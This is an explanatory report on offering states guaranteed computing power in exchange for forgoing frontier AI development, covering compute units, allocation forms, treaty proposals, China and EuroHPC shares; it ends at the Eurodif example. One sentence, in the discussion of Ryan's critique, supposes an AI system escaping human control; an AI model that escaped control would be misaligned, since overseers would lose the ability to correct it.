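# Guaranteed computing power as an inducement for states to forgo frontier AI development

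## What does it mean to offer a country compute in return for restraint?

Compute is the computing power used to train and run AI systems. Under some proposals for international agreements on AI, a state would promise not to develop frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose AI systems at a given time. In return, it would receive a guaranteed amount of compute, called a compute quota, for other uses, such as running existing models in its hospitals and doing ordinary scientific work. A state that accepts this bargain is a forgoing state, and a state that controls chips or data centers and provides the compute is a supplier state.

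How much a state gives up by promising not to develop frontier AI depends on the state. In *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development*, Abecassis, Barry and colleagues (2025) project that the cost of the leading training run will rise from $0.5 billion in 2025 to $6.6 billion in 2028, and the cost of the leading computing cluster from $3 billion to $20.6 billion. They doubt that any single mid-sized economy could sustain a frontier program on domestic compute without something like a war economy. Such a country would give up little that it could have done alone, but it would lose the option of building frontier AI with other countries, which Abecassis and colleagues recommend. The United States would have to close the world's leading programs in exchange for compute it already has. China's case is less clear, because American export controls keep it short of good chips.

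### Units, and a worked example

One FLOP is a single arithmetic operation by a computer. Training runs are measured in FLOP, and chip speeds in FLOP per second. Because chips differ widely, analysts convert them into H100-equivalents. One H100-equivalent is the amount of AI hardware that does the work of one Nvidia H100, a data-center chip that performs about 10^15 FLOP per second at 16-bit precision (the precision is the number of binary digits the chip uses for each number). *AI Chip Users Documentation*, from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI hardware, instead compares chips by their rated 8-bit speed, which for the H100 is 1,979 teraFLOP per second, or nearly 2 × 10^15 FLOP per second. A treaty that promised a number of FLOP without specifying the precision would leave a factor of two open to dispute.

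No real job reaches the speed on the specification sheet, since chips spend part of their time waiting for data from memory or from one another. The share that a job does achieve is its utilization. The length of a training run then follows from one line of arithmetic:

time = size of the run in FLOP ÷ (number of chips × speed of each chip × utilization)

Assuming 40 percent utilization, 10,000 H100-equivalents deliver 4 × 10^18 FLOP per second, so a run of 10^26 FLOP takes 2.5 × 10^7 seconds, or about 289 days. The same run takes 29 days on 100,000 chips, if utilization holds up in the larger cluster, and nearly eight years on 1,000. At 30 percent utilization, the run on 10,000 chips takes 386 days. At 40 percent, the run uses roughly 69 million chip-hours however many chips share it, so a quota can be set as a number of chips or as a number of chip-hours per year.

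Training is the computation that creates or improves a model, and inference is the computation that runs the finished model to produce answers or actions. Abecassis and colleagues point out that the cost of inference grows with the number of users in each country, while the cost of training does not depend on population. A country of fifty million needs about ten times as much inference as a country of five million with the same habits. A state that forgoes frontier development would therefore want its quota mostly for inference, and would need more as its people took up AI.

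Much of the same hardware can be used for both training and inference, so a supplier that provides chips for inference may also be providing the means to train. For example, Huawei's documentation for its data center at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, describes servers for both large-model training and inference (Cottier and Bye, 2026, *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap*).

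### Why compute can be allocated at all

The usual argument that governments can ration and distribute compute comes from *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024), which held that compute is detectable, excludable and quantifiable, and that its supply chain is extremely concentrated. *Verification of Frontier AI*, a brief by independent scientists on the UN Scientific Advisory Board, lists the same properties after a more basic one, that compute is necessary. According to the brief, the compute used in frontier training has doubled about every six months for a decade. If a state could reach the frontier without large amounts of compute, granting or withholding it would have little effect.

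Large-scale AI work is detectable because it takes thousands of specialized chips, a large building and a great deal of electricity. Cottier and Bye used satellite images and public sources, with no inspector on site, to estimate that the Horinger campus has up to 286 megawatts of power for AI equipment and about 7 percent of the computing capacity of Colossus 2, SpaceX's data center in Tennessee and the largest in the world. A supplier state could look in the same way for a large second facility that a forgoing state had not declared. Such images show a site's rough capacity but not what its chips compute.

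Excludability means that a chip's owner can keep others from using it. Sellers can refuse to ship hardware, and cloud providers can refuse to open an account. Governments have begun to regulate cloud access too. The US Commerce Department issued a rule on remote access in November 2026, according to *The China syndrome threatens America's AI lead even with chip controls* (2026). The UN brief treats excludability as an inducement, since a system that opened large-scale compute only to certified developers from participating jurisdictions would give them an economic reason to comply. A quota would go further by entitling participants to compute, not just permitting them to buy it.

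Controls on compute can be evaded, though. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* estimates that smugglers brought between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents into China through 2025. The median estimate, 660,000, would be about a third of all the compute in the country. Customs records suggest one route. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024–25, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports. If China can get a third of its compute despite controls, a supplier cannot assume that a state that forgoes frontier development will have only its quota.

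Because compute is quantifiable, a supplier can promise a specific amount, and both sides can check whether it was delivered. But fixing the amount of compute does not fix what a state can do with it. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) finds that OLMo 3.1 Think 32B matches Grok 4 closely on several benchmarks with nearly 90 times fewer parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model). The report attributes this to pruning, deduplication and curation alone. As methods improve, a constant quota in H100-equivalents allows its holder to do more each year, including things that the agreement may have meant to prevent.

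A few companies dominate the supply chain for AI chips. The Taiwanese company TSMC makes almost every leading AI chip, and Nvidia's designs account for over 60 percent of the world's AI compute, according to Stanford HAI. A state that dislikes the terms of an American offer will not easily find another seller. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei will produce less than 4 percent as much AI compute as Nvidia in 2026, mainly because it is short of high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory that sits beside the processor. If Huawei had to rely on Chinese-made memory alone, its output could stay at around 1 percent of Nvidia's through 2028.

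Data, algorithms and trained models have almost none of these properties. Sastry and colleagues call them non-rivalrous, because one person's use takes nothing away from anyone else's, and copies cost next to nothing. This makes them poor inducements for a long agreement. A country that received a copy of a powerful model in return for restraint would still have it after abandoning that restraint, and could pass it to others. An hour on a chip goes to only one user at a time, and a supplier can provide hours for years as long as the restraint continues, then stop in the month that the other side breaks its word.

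### A floor and a ceiling

A compute quota entitles a state to a minimum amount of computing power, while a compute cap sets a maximum, which can apply to a single training run, a facility or a whole country. Sastry and colleagues list mechanisms of both sorts. They include redistributing AI development and deployment across countries under "allocation", and compute caps under "enforcement". An offer of compute for restraint usually needs something from each list, because a guarantee alone would add to whatever the state could buy elsewhere, and a cap alone would restrict the state without giving it anything in return.

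The same number can be both the guaranteed minimum and the permitted maximum. If an agreement guarantees a country 10,000 H100-equivalents and forbids it to have more, the supplier breaches the agreement by delivering only 8,000, and the country breaches it by acquiring 12,000. The parties could also guarantee 10,000 but set the maximum at 30,000, leaving the country free to buy up to 20,000 more on the market.

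The floor and ceiling are hard to compare when they are stated in different units. At 40 percent utilization, 10,000 H100-equivalents perform about 1.3 × 10^26 FLOP in a year. Under a cap of 10^25 FLOP per training run, the country could still carry out twelve such runs annually, or one run and a great deal of inference. The cap limits how much compute may go into any one model while leaving the total large. One mechanism Sastry and colleagues suggest is to enforce caps physically by limiting the network connections between chips. Large training runs need thousands of chips that constantly exchange results, whereas many inference jobs fit on a few. Chips with restricted links could therefore meet the floor while making the largest runs hard to carry out.

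### Who has compute now

The offer has value because most countries have very little compute. As of May 2025, the United States had about three-quarters of the world's AI computing clusters by performance and China had 15 percent, according to Epoch AI, while Germany, Japan and France had marginal shares. Abecassis and colleagues cite the same data and put the European Union at 5 percent. In October 2026, Epoch AI used customs records and domestic production to estimate that, since 2022, 72 percent of AI compute had ended up in the United States and about 10 percent in China, including chips China makes itself. That leaves roughly 18 percent for all other countries combined.

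The older estimate of China's share, 15 percent, counts clusters that researchers could identify, while the newer one, 10 percent, follows chip shipments, so the difference is not evidence of a decline. The known clusters are also a small sample. Abecassis and colleagues' chart for October 2025 shows 1,079,000 H100-equivalents in the United States, 231,000 in China and 79,000 in the rest of the G7. These add up to about 1.4 million, while Stanford HAI puts the world total at 17.1 million. The United States has a wide lead under either method, but the exact share of a smaller country is much less certain.

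Outside the two leading countries, the shortage of computing power can be severe. *The Compute Coalition* (2026), written by Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy with Teddy Tawil for the Carnegie Endowment, reports that all of Europe's major publicly reported AI data centers together appear to hold less computing power than one Amazon-Anthropic cluster in New Carlisle, Indiana. Australia, Italy and South Korea had no major publicly known concentration of AI chips in operation.

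Even a state with enough money cannot quickly build up its own computing power. AI chips cost tens of thousands of dollars each and demand still exceeds supply, according to Epoch AI's *Topic Overview* (2026). At that price, 10,000 chips cost hundreds of millions of dollars. Many governments could afford this, but they would also need a building and a grid connection. Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy conclude from their financial model that time to power matters more than electricity prices or tax incentives. A one-year delay would cost an illustrative 100-megawatt American data center more than $500 million over its life. A supplier with machines already running can therefore offer a state several years' head start as well as hardware. The same reasoning suggests that a glut of chips and power would make the offer less valuable, and that a state already building its own sites will value it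 less than a state with none.

Companies own most of this capacity. Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71 percent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, by Epoch AI's count. A supplier state that promised a quota would have to buy the capacity from such companies, compel them to provide it, or build its own.

### The forms an offer can take

A country can use compute without having it at home. As *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) notes, the location of a machine does not necessarily determine who uses it, since many are available remotely through cloud services. The offer can accordingly take four main forms:

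- Chips on national soil: the supplier sells or gives hardware, and the forgoing state runs it in its own data centers.
- Cloud credits: the supplier pays for an allowance that the state's users spend with a commercial cloud provider.
- Reserved capacity: the operator of a monitored or jointly run data center sets aside chips or machine time for the state.
- A hosted reserve: a stock of compute belongs to the state, or remains reserved for it, and stands in another country.

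These forms of compute differ most in who could switch the machines off. If the chips are in the forgoing state's own buildings, the supplier can withhold spare parts and the next delivery but cannot easily recover what it has sent, and the state could use the chips for forbidden training. With cloud credits, the provider can close the account the same day. Reserved capacity and hosted reserves fall somewhere between, depending on who guards the building and who must consent to a shutdown. The UN Scientific Advisory Board describes one possible setting, a neutral data center that the parties jointly build and physically secure.

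## Who has proposed this, and what exactly would they offer?

A supplier state could promise to let a state that forgoes frontier AI development buy chips that it denies to others, to pay part of that state's compute costs, or to guarantee it a stated amount of compute regardless of prices and supply. Writers on AI agreements often call all of these "access to compute", but their value to the recipient varies greatly.

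Suppose a country wants 10,000 H100-equivalents in a year when the price of chips doubles and manufacturers sell out. If it only has permission to buy, it must wait its turn and pay the new price, or go without. A subsidy that would have covered the whole purchase at the old price now buys 5,000, if anyone will sell them. A guaranteed share requires the supplier state to provide all 10,000, even if it has to take them from its own companies. A supplier state gives up little by granting permission, and its companies profit from the sales, which may help explain why permission is the most common offer.

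Scholefield, Martin and Barten (2025), in *International Agreements on AI Safety*, reviewed treaty proposals published since 2023 and found three inducements besides reducing risk: a joint research project, the distribution of AI resources and technology, and conditions on trade. Their example of the third is a plan by Robert Trager and colleagues for an international body that would certify states' AI regulation. Certified states would have to restrict trade in AI products with uncertified ones. The plan would reward certified states with access to each other's markets, and several authors have applied the same idea to chips.

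### Permission to buy

Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, proposed a Secure Chips Agreement modeled on the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT). Under Article III of the NPT, parties may not export nuclear material or processing equipment to a state unless it complies with the safeguards of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), whose inspectors check that civilian material stays in civilian use. Under Belfield's agreement, a new International AI Agency would develop safeguards for frontier AI and monitor each state's compliance, and the parties would export large quantities of state-of-the-art chips only to states that complied.

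A state that joined would give up unregulated frontier development, but it could still build frontier AI. Its government would have to align its rules with the agency's safeguards and track the advanced chips on its territory. In return, the state could accumulate large amounts of compute at its own expense. Belfield doesn't name an amount, and the scheme doesn't need one, because the parties promise only to stop denying the state access to compute.

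The penalty for breaking the rules is being barred from buying more chips. Belfield argues that this is a strong threat because chips go out of date within years or even months, so nobody can stockpile enough to keep competing. That argument fits a company racing at the frontier better than a state that has given up frontier development. A country that mostly runs existing models in its hospitals and ministries could manage for some time on the chips it had already bought.

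Belfield's agreement would need few active members, because the companies that dominate the supply chain are based in the United States, Taiwan, the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea. Belfield expects these countries to take part because they fear a "compute haven", a country that attracts AI developers by leaving them unregulated. Large buyers without much AI regulation, such as the United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia, might resent the terms.

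Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, proposed a looser arrangement in June 2026. His *Policy on the AI Exponential* calls for a coalition of democracies whose members would "freely share chips" and chipmaking equipment with each other and work together to deny both to adversaries. "Share" seems to mean that members would not restrict sales to one another, since Amodei discusses it alongside export controls and mentions no free transfers. Members would coordinate their rules on AI risk, help defend each other, and reject the use of AI for repression, but they would not have to stop frontier development.

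Amodei describes no governing body for this coalition. It would rest on coordination among sovereign states, so the governments of the chip-making countries would presumably keep deciding who gets the chips. Amodei comes closest to an obligation to supply compute in a passage on mutual defense, where the coalition would collectively ensure sufficient production of several things, including drones, cyberdefenses and "classified AI compute". This is a target for the coalition as a whole and gives no member a claim to a share.

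The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit whose staff regard superintelligent AI as a threat to human survival, has published the most detailed text. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) contains draft articles of a treaty under which all parties, including the United States and China, would give up large-scale AI training and research toward superintelligence. This differs from a bargain in which suppliers keep their own frontier programs and provide computing power to states that forgo theirs.

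In exchange, only parties could own and operate monitored AI chips. A Coalition Technical Body would track chips from the factory onward and approve every transfer. By default, it would approve sales within and between parties and deny sales to anyone else. An Executive Council, at first only the United States and China, would decide by consensus, and either country could veto the technical body's decisions. Scher and colleagues are stricter about chipmaking equipment because a factory could supply a country for many years after it left the agreement, while chips typically last a few years. A party could obtain this equipment only if the whole council agreed.

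A version of the treaty accompanies *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the 2025 book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares. The treaty's notes describe the ability to make and possess chips without a protective response from other states as a "positive incentive to join". The incentive is incomplete because, unless the parties also banned it, a country outside the treaty could still run its models on monitored chips rented over the internet from a member's data center. That country would have no chips of its own and no say in the rules.

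The draft by Scher and colleagues permits chip ownership but does not guarantee compute. The technical body can override the presumption of approval. If it cannot verify that chips are not being used for forbidden work, their owner must switch them off, and inspectors check that they stay off. The Executive Council may also limit global AI chip production each year to a level that would replace aging chips and allow "modest expansion for approved applications".

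Without quotas, such a production limit could largely preserve the current distribution of AI compute, most of which is in the United States. This would happen if factories made little more than replacements and existing owners bought them. A country with no chips when the treaty took effect would have to compete with every other buyer for the small surplus. The draft's articles on chip production and transfer contain no rule for dividing it.

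### Subsidized access

A country too poor to buy chips gains little from permission to buy them. In *Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing*, Dennis, Manning and colleagues (2025) consider how richer states could help such countries. They doubt that frontier states will buy chips for other governments, because frontier states want to accumulate chips and control who has them. They consider two other methods more feasible.

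Several states or international organizations could build a shared pool of compute, much as European governments pooled their money for the particle physics laboratory CERN. The pool's managers would admit users according to criteria worked out with the intended beneficiaries, which might include where the users are and whether their work would help low- and middle-income countries. Alternatively, governments, philanthropists, international institutions or technology companies could subsidize compute for chosen developers by paying for either chips or cloud services. Dennis and colleagues point out that cloud subsidies are more flexible, because the recipient avoids a large investment in hardware and the provider can raise, lower or withdraw the allowance.

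In both schemes the compute goes to developers and other users, so a country's universities might receive a good deal of it without the government gaining a right to any. The pool's managers or the subsidy's donors decide how much to give and when to stop. Dennis and colleagues do not suggest an amount for any country.

Governments have offered modest sums compared with the price of hardware. Dennis and colleagues cite an American partnership that pledged $100 million in 2024 for training and wider access to AI in developing countries. Scher and colleagues put the price of sixteen H100 chips at about $500,000 in 2025, or about $31,000 each. At that price, the partnership's entire budget would have bought only about 3,200 chips, with nothing left for buildings, electricity or training.

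Most of these subsidies would come without conditions, since their purpose is development. But Dennis and colleagues also discuss sharing AI's benefits in exchange for restraint. Access could depend on joining agreements to reduce AI risks. Frontier states could also share with countries behind the frontier to keep them from pursuing risky development of their own. If the promise to share were credible, a country might gain more by cutting its own AI investment and taking its share than by entering a race it would probably lose.

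Dennis and colleagues mention financial windfalls and useful technologies for this purpose, and compute may suit it less well. They cite modeling by Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, who found that some kinds of sharing could intensify a race, because a lagging state that receives the leader's technology may come close enough to think it can win. Compute poses the same danger if it could train a frontier model, and less if it can only run existing models, so the kind of compute offered may matter as much as the quantity.

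### Who comes closest to a guaranteed share?

*Chips for Peace* (O'Keefe, 2024) suggested that a state might receive guaranteed computing power under an agreement. The title recalls Atoms for Peace, the 1953 speech in which President Eisenhower set out a plan to promote peaceful uses of nuclear technology while limiting its dangers. Members of O'Keefe's arrangement would regulate frontier AI at home, share the benefits of safe systems, and keep nonmembers from undermining either effort, partly through export controls on chips and cloud computing.

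O'Keefe would let recipient states choose among benefits that include "dedicated inference capacity", subsidized use of frontier models, help adapting models to local needs, support for domestic skills and industry, and cash. Dedicated capacity is closer to a quota than a subsidy is, because other users cannot outbid the country for it. O'Keefe would also require the states that gain most from frontier AI to contribute, whereas the donors that Dennis and colleagues describe mostly give by choice.

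O'Keefe does not specify how much computing capacity states would receive, where the machines would be, or how long the entitlement would last. O'Keefe leaves these details open deliberately, arguing that the likely recipients will have different needs and should be "in the driver's seat" when members work out what to share. Members would negotiate common safety standards through an intergovernmental organization and write them into their own laws. Inspections and reviews by other members would check compliance, and a state that did not comply would risk expulsion and the loss of frontier hardware and software.

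Members would only have to regulate frontier AI, not forgo it. That is a light burden for a country with no frontier developers, and even a small amount of dedicated computing capacity might be enough to compensate for it. A country would presumably want more capacity in exchange for promising never to develop frontier AI.

O'Keefe also warns that a recipient might leave the agreement and keep the compute and models it had received, so any benefit would have to be useful to the recipient yet "robust to their defection". *Sharing the AI Windfall*, an essay on how the United States could use AI's benefits as a bargaining tool, suggests that the country could offer monitored compute that can be used only for inference. Once the technology exists, it could instead offer chips with built-in controls that permit only certain training runs, such as those below a set size. According to the essay,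 ordinary compute is riskier to give because the recipient might use it to overtake the giver. The essay gives no quantities either.

None of these proposals offers a guaranteed share in the full sense. To turn dedicated inference capacity into a compute quota, negotiators would have to specify an amount and a unit, because otherwise a supplier could meet its obligation with a single rack of servers. They would also need a rule for who goes short when chips are scarce, and a remedy if the supplier fails to deliver.

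The nuclear treaty that inspired O'Keefe and Belfield lacks such terms too. Article IV of the NPT recognizes a right to peaceful nuclear energy and commits parties to facilitate the exchange of equipment and materials, but it doesn't entitle any country to a specific number of reactors or tons of fuel. O'Keefe acknowledges that some people in the Global South feel that programs like the IAEA's have fallen short of their aspirations. A specified amount would at least let a recipient show that a supplier had delivered too little.

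### Should a rival receive compute?

China is the hardest case for any of these offers. It has the strongest frontier AI industry after the United States, so Americans would gain more from its restraint than from any other country's. It is also the main target of American chip export controls.

The MIRI draft would offer China the most generous terms. As a party to the agreement, China could buy chips with a presumption of approval, and its seat on the Executive Council would give it a veto over the technical body that handles transfers. Neither country could carry out large training runs, and inspectors would monitor the chips, so extra chips would do less to help China overtake the United States while the agreement held. They would still help China if it broke the agreement. The United States would keep its own veto over purchases of chipmaking equipment, which would have the longest-lasting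 effect.

Amodei wants China to cooperate on safety without receiving American chips. In September 2026, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) set out a three-step plan to slow the advance of AI capabilities so that safety work could keep up. In the last step, democratic governments would coordinate with authoritarian ones as far as possible, while taking seriously the difficulty of verifying compliance. Two months later, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) summarized this step as coordination with China on AI safety "while also holding the line on export controls".

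On those terms, China's only reward would be the slowdown itself, which would reduce the danger it faces from reckless American development. It would remain short of chips. Amodei supports these terms because he believes authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first. Anthropic's *Two scenarios for the US and China in 2028* likewise credits export controls with protecting the democracies' lead in compute, which it calls the most important ingredient of frontier models. Anthropic also has a commercial interest in the controls because it competes with Chinese developers.

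Dennis and colleagues are more open to an offer. They suggest that the United States might share some benefits with competitor states, with restrictions and conditions, to reassure them that their basic economic and security interests would survive. They acknowledge that such programs would face greater political and security obstacles than sharing with friendly countries. But they are considering a future in which the United States has already gained an extremely dominant position in AI. Amodei is writing about the current contest, so the two positions conflict less than they first appear to.

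However, *Sharing the AI Windfall* points out that a country with a decisive lead might be able to break almost any promise with few consequences, and its rivals would know this. American assurances to China would then be least believable when Dennis and colleagues would have the United States give them, after it has become dominant. If the United States made its offer earlier, while China could still retaliate, the promise would be easier to believe, but the compute would do more to help a competitor.

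The same essay argues that ordinary benefits probably could not persuade China to stop developing very advanced AI. China might fear that the United States would later break the deal and keep control of a powerful technology, leaving China with little in return. The essay therefore distinguishes benefit-sharing, which leaves the balance of power roughly unchanged, from power-sharing, which significantly strengthens the recipient. Examples of power-sharing include national security technology and rights of control over the most advanced American models. The essay also suggests that China could halt its program without dismantling it, so that it could restart if the United States cheated.

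Compute could count as either, depending on where it is and what it can do. The United States could cut off China's access to inference time in an American data center, so offering it would do little to calm the fear of betrayal. A large stock of unrestricted chips in China would address that fear but would also give China the means to resume frontier training.

Belfield and O'Keefe take positions between these. Belfield expects the International AI Agency to consist of American allies without China, because of general hostility, Chinese anger at the export controls and Western fear of espionage. Even so, Belfield argues that the Secure Chips Agreement would improve China's position in one respect. The export controls in force when Belfield wrote in 2024 cut off advanced chips altogether, while the agreement would offer a way to loosen the restriction if China gave verifiable assurances.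 O'Keefe leaves open whether membership should be limited to democracies.

### A bargain for allies, or for everyone

Critics soon objected that Amodei's June essay, by proposing a club of democracies, abandons the best feature of the nuclear regime, which is that it was meant for rivals as well as friends. Ryan (2026), in *The Limits of a Coalition of Democracies*, published by the Toda Peace Institute, observes that Amodei repeatedly compares AI with nuclear weapons but makes little use of the institutions that governments built to control them, such as the NPT and the IAEA's safeguards. In Amodei's plan, universal membership is a distant hope. The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook* similarly calls the plan "Cold War logic in AI clothing".

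Ryan's argument is mainly about whether the coalition would work. Neither a pathogen designed with AI's help nor an AI system that had escaped human control would stop at the coalition's borders. Inspectors need access to the places where the danger lies, which may be outside the coalition. Governments are also more likely to obey rules they helped write. Ryan adds that developing countries appear in Amodei's plan only as recipients of benefits the coalition may choose to distribute, although many are among the most exposed because they have weak health systems and poor cyberdefenses.

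Ryan concedes that verification might fail. In 2001, the United States rejected a draft inspection protocol for the Biological Weapons Convention, and ten years of negotiation collapsed. Ryan sees this as a reason to start designing inspections early.

Amodei's essay partly addresses Ryan's concern. The coalition would begin with democracies, then admit less naturally aligned countries willing to meet its standards, and "ideally, the entire world would eventually join". Chips and the other benefits of membership are meant to attract new members. The September plan goes further, since it includes coordination with authoritarian governments whether or not they join. But it does not offer an exchange like the one at the center of the nuclear regime, in which states that gave up nuclear weapons gained access to civilian nuclear technology.

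Ryan does not ask for that exchange either. The essay ends with four recommendations, including a United Nations process on verification and a widely accepted body with authority to restrict the most dangerous systems, but none concerns chip supply. A full equivalent of the nuclear bargain would require the United States to sell chips to China if China accepted limits and inspection. Of the proposals here, the MIRI draft goes furthest toward this.

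Scher and colleagues note that the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty has 191 parties, yet India, Pakistan and Israel acquired nuclear weapons outside it, and North Korea did so after leaving. They consider a single superintelligence built by a non-member as dangerous as a mass thermonuclear exchange, so they propose backing the offer of chips with sanctions and, as a last resort, action to disrupt a forbidden project.

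A coalition that withholds chips also depends on outsiders being unable to make their own. O'Keefe warned in 2024 that Chips for Peace would be seriously weakened if China built an independent chip industry and did not join. That has not happened yet, since Huawei's output is still a small fraction of Nvidia's.

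## How would a reserved share of a jointly run data center work?

The machines that provide O'Keefe's "dedicated inference capacity" could be housed in a data center that several states fund and govern together. European governments already share supercomputers this way through the European High Performance Computing Joint Undertaking (EuroHPC), a public body in Luxembourg that buys machines with EU and national money. Its members get their shares of machine time by paying for them, not by giving up AI development, but EuroHPC has had to write rules for many of the practical problems that a compute quota would raise.

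### Chips, hours or a place in the queue

If a state is due a tenth of a site with 100,000 identical chips, the agreement could assign the state 10,000 particular chips that nobody else may use. It could also entitle the state to 10 percent of the machine's time, or 87.6 million chip-hours a year, on whichever chips are free. Or it could promise only that the state's jobs go to the front of the queue.

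With its own 10,000 chips, the state can start a job at any moment, however many other users are waiting. But it can never use more than 10,000, and they sit idle when it has no work for them. A state with a tenth of the data center's hours could instead run 40,000 chips for a quarter of the year. That suits a large scientific simulation, but the state may have to wait in a week when every member wants the machine. Even with priority in the queue, it would have to wait for chips to come free. *Responsible use*, a training guide for users of EuroHPC's LUMI supercomputer in Finland, explains that jobs on a supercomputer run until they finish and are never interrupted to make room for others.

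Waiting is a bigger problem for inference than for most science. A climate researcher can usually wait a few days for computing time, but a hospital that uses a model to read scans cannot. A state that wants its quota mainly for inference therefore needs a minimum number of chips at every hour, even if the rest of its share comes as pooled time. Its demand will also vary over the day. If its hospitals and ministries need 15,000 chips by day and 5,000 by night, a fixed block of 10,000 matches the average but falls 5,000 short every day. Partners in distant time zones could cover each other's peaks by pooling their chips.

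Suppose that 2,000 of the 100,000 chips break. If all of them belong to the state's own block, it loses a fifth of its compute until someone repairs them. If the members share hours, each loses 2 percent, and the state still has the equivalent of 9,800 chips. Under queue priority, users further back absorb most of the loss. An agreement could also promise 10,000 *working* chips and oblige the operator to replace broken ones from the common pool, which would give the state the certainty of a fixed block without the risk of losing compute when its own chips break.

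An upgrade has the opposite effect. If the operator adds 50,000 chips that are each twice as fast as the old ones, the site's capacity doubles. A state that was assigned particular chips still has only those chips. A state entitled to 10 percent of the computing time doubles its compute if the percentage applies to the whole site, but gains nothing if it applies only to the original machine. A state with queue priority can use the new chips, but still has no definite amount of compute.

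### How EuroHPC divides a machine

*Council Regulation (EU) 2021/1173* (Council of the European Union, 2021) sets EuroHPC's current rules. EuroHPC owns the most powerful machines, and a "hosting entity" representing one state or a consortium of states operates each one. The EU receives access time in proportion to its share of the cost of buying and running the machine, up to 50 percent. On mid-range machines the limit is 35 percent. The host state or consortium receives the rest.

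The EU's share of access time strictly follows its contribution. The states agree among themselves how to divide the rest, although the regulation's preamble says that their contributions should translate into shares of access time. Suppose a machine costs €500 million over its life and the EU pays half. Three states pay €150 million, €75 million and €25 million. If they divide their half by contribution, they receive 30, 15 and 5 percent of the machine's time. A fourth state may join later, as the Netherlands did at LUMI, but its time has to come out of the other states' shares and not the EU's half, presumably in exchange for covering part of what those states would have paid.

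Only the states' half resembles a set of national quotas. EuroHPC awards most of the EU's half to individual projects through peer review. Public-sector users pay nothing, and EuroHPC may sell up to 20 percent of the EU's half to commercial users at market prices. Researchers from a small country can win a good deal of this computing time, but their government is not entitled to any of it.

Contributions also bring votes. Under the regulation's preamble, only the EU and states that contribute resources should vote on the purchase and operation of a machine. If a supplier state paid for a forgoing state's share, the supplier might also get the vote. The forgoing state would need the agreement to give it a seat of its own.

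### Sweden's share of LUMI

LUMI follows the same pattern. According to LUMI's *Resource allocation*, half of the machine's resources belong to EuroHPC and half to the consortium countries, whose shares are based on what each has paid. No partner has dedicated hardware. Each country allocates its computing hours under its own policies, and all jobs go through the same queue.

Sweden's share of LUMI's computing time depends on the machine's capacity and on how much Sweden paid. LUMI's *GPU nodes* lists 2,978 servers with four GPUs each (GPUs are the processors that do most AI work). Running without a break, those 11,912 GPUs would supply 104.3 million GPU-hours a year. The service description from LUMI (2025) sets a target of 97 percent availability, which allows about eleven days of downtime and leaves 101.2 million. Sweden paid about 3.5 percent of the funding, according to NAISS's *LUMI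 Sweden Fall 2022*, a call for proposals from the organization that allocates supercomputer time to Swedish researchers. It should therefore receive about 3.5 million GPU-hours a year, the output of some 400 GPUs running all year.

The hours on offer have been both lower and higher than that. For 2023, NAISS had 3.0 million GPU-hours available and researchers requested 2.6 million. For 2025, NAISS's *LUMI Sweden Fall 2024* listed 5.4 million available and 5.67 million requested, with Sweden's contribution still at about 3.5 percent. The 2025 availability figure cannot be 3.5 percent of one year's output, because the whole machine would then have to supply 154 million GPU-hours, about 50 percent more than it can. Perhaps the allocators carried over unused time from earlier years, or promised more than they had because some projects never use their full allocation. The reserved share is also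 uncertain, because the Swedish Research Council's *Large-scale computational resources* puts it at just over 3 percent.

A state may also be unable to use all the hours it is allocated. CSC, the Finnish computing center that operates LUMI, warns applicants that the hours it grants are an upper limit and that a project may end before using them all, and it advises them to allow for time in the queue. Even the largest holders face this risk, including Finland, whose annual allocation is about 26 million GPU-hours, roughly a quarter of the machine. A treaty that promised a state 3.5 million hours would have to specify whether the supplier met its obligation by crediting the hours to an account or only once the chips had run the state's jobs for that long.

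### What changes with AI gigafactories

In January 2026, the Council of the European Union amended the EuroHPC regulation to provide for "AI gigafactories", data centers large enough both to develop very large AI models and to run them for many users. According to an explanatory note to the Council of the European Union's *Council Regulation amending Regulation (EU) 2021/1173 as regards EuroHPC* (2025), the draft that governments discussed in November 2025, each is expected to have more than 100,000 advanced AI chips, compared with 25,000 in the largest of EuroHPC's existing AI machines. The note's cost estimate is €3 billion to €5 billion per site. EuroHPC opened the tender at the end of July 2026, according to EuroHPC JU (2026).

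Private investment changes how shares are divided in a gigafactory. The EU may pay up to 17 percent of the capital cost of the computing equipment, and one or more states must at least match it. A consortium, which may include technology companies, pays the rest and all the running costs. If the EU pays its maximum and the states only match it, governments will cover 34 percent of the equipment cost, whereas they paid for all of LUMI. The November draft made access time proportional to these capital contributions. Under that rule, paying 10 percent of the capital cost would secure the use of 10,000 chips in a gigafactory with 100,000.

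The EU may also commit in advance to buying access time of the same value for at least five years, without taking ownership. A supplier state could do this on behalf of a forgoing state without building anything. The money would probably buy fewer hours than a capital contribution of the same size, because the price would have to cover the operator's electricity and staff costs. The buyer would also have no hardware of its own to fall back on if the operator went bankrupt.

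A non-member country can sign a cooperation agreement that lets its companies join a consortium and use the machines, but the amendment restricts or excludes participants that threaten the EU's security or strategic interests. It also allows EuroHPC to give free computing time to European projects that build open frontier models. A state that had agreed to forgo frontier AI development but held a share in a gigafactory would thus have access to equipment designed for that work, and inspectors would need some way to tell what it was using the machines for.

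### Iran's tenth of Eurodif

EuroHPC's members are on good terms, so its record is little guide to what happens to a share when the host and the holder are in a dispute. The nuclear industry has such a case in Eurodif, a company that several European countries founded in 1973 to enrich uranium at a plant in Tricastin, France. Enrichment turns natural uranium into reactor fuel and, if taken much further, into material for bombs. Governments have therefore long been interested in plants that serve several countries while only one holds the technology.

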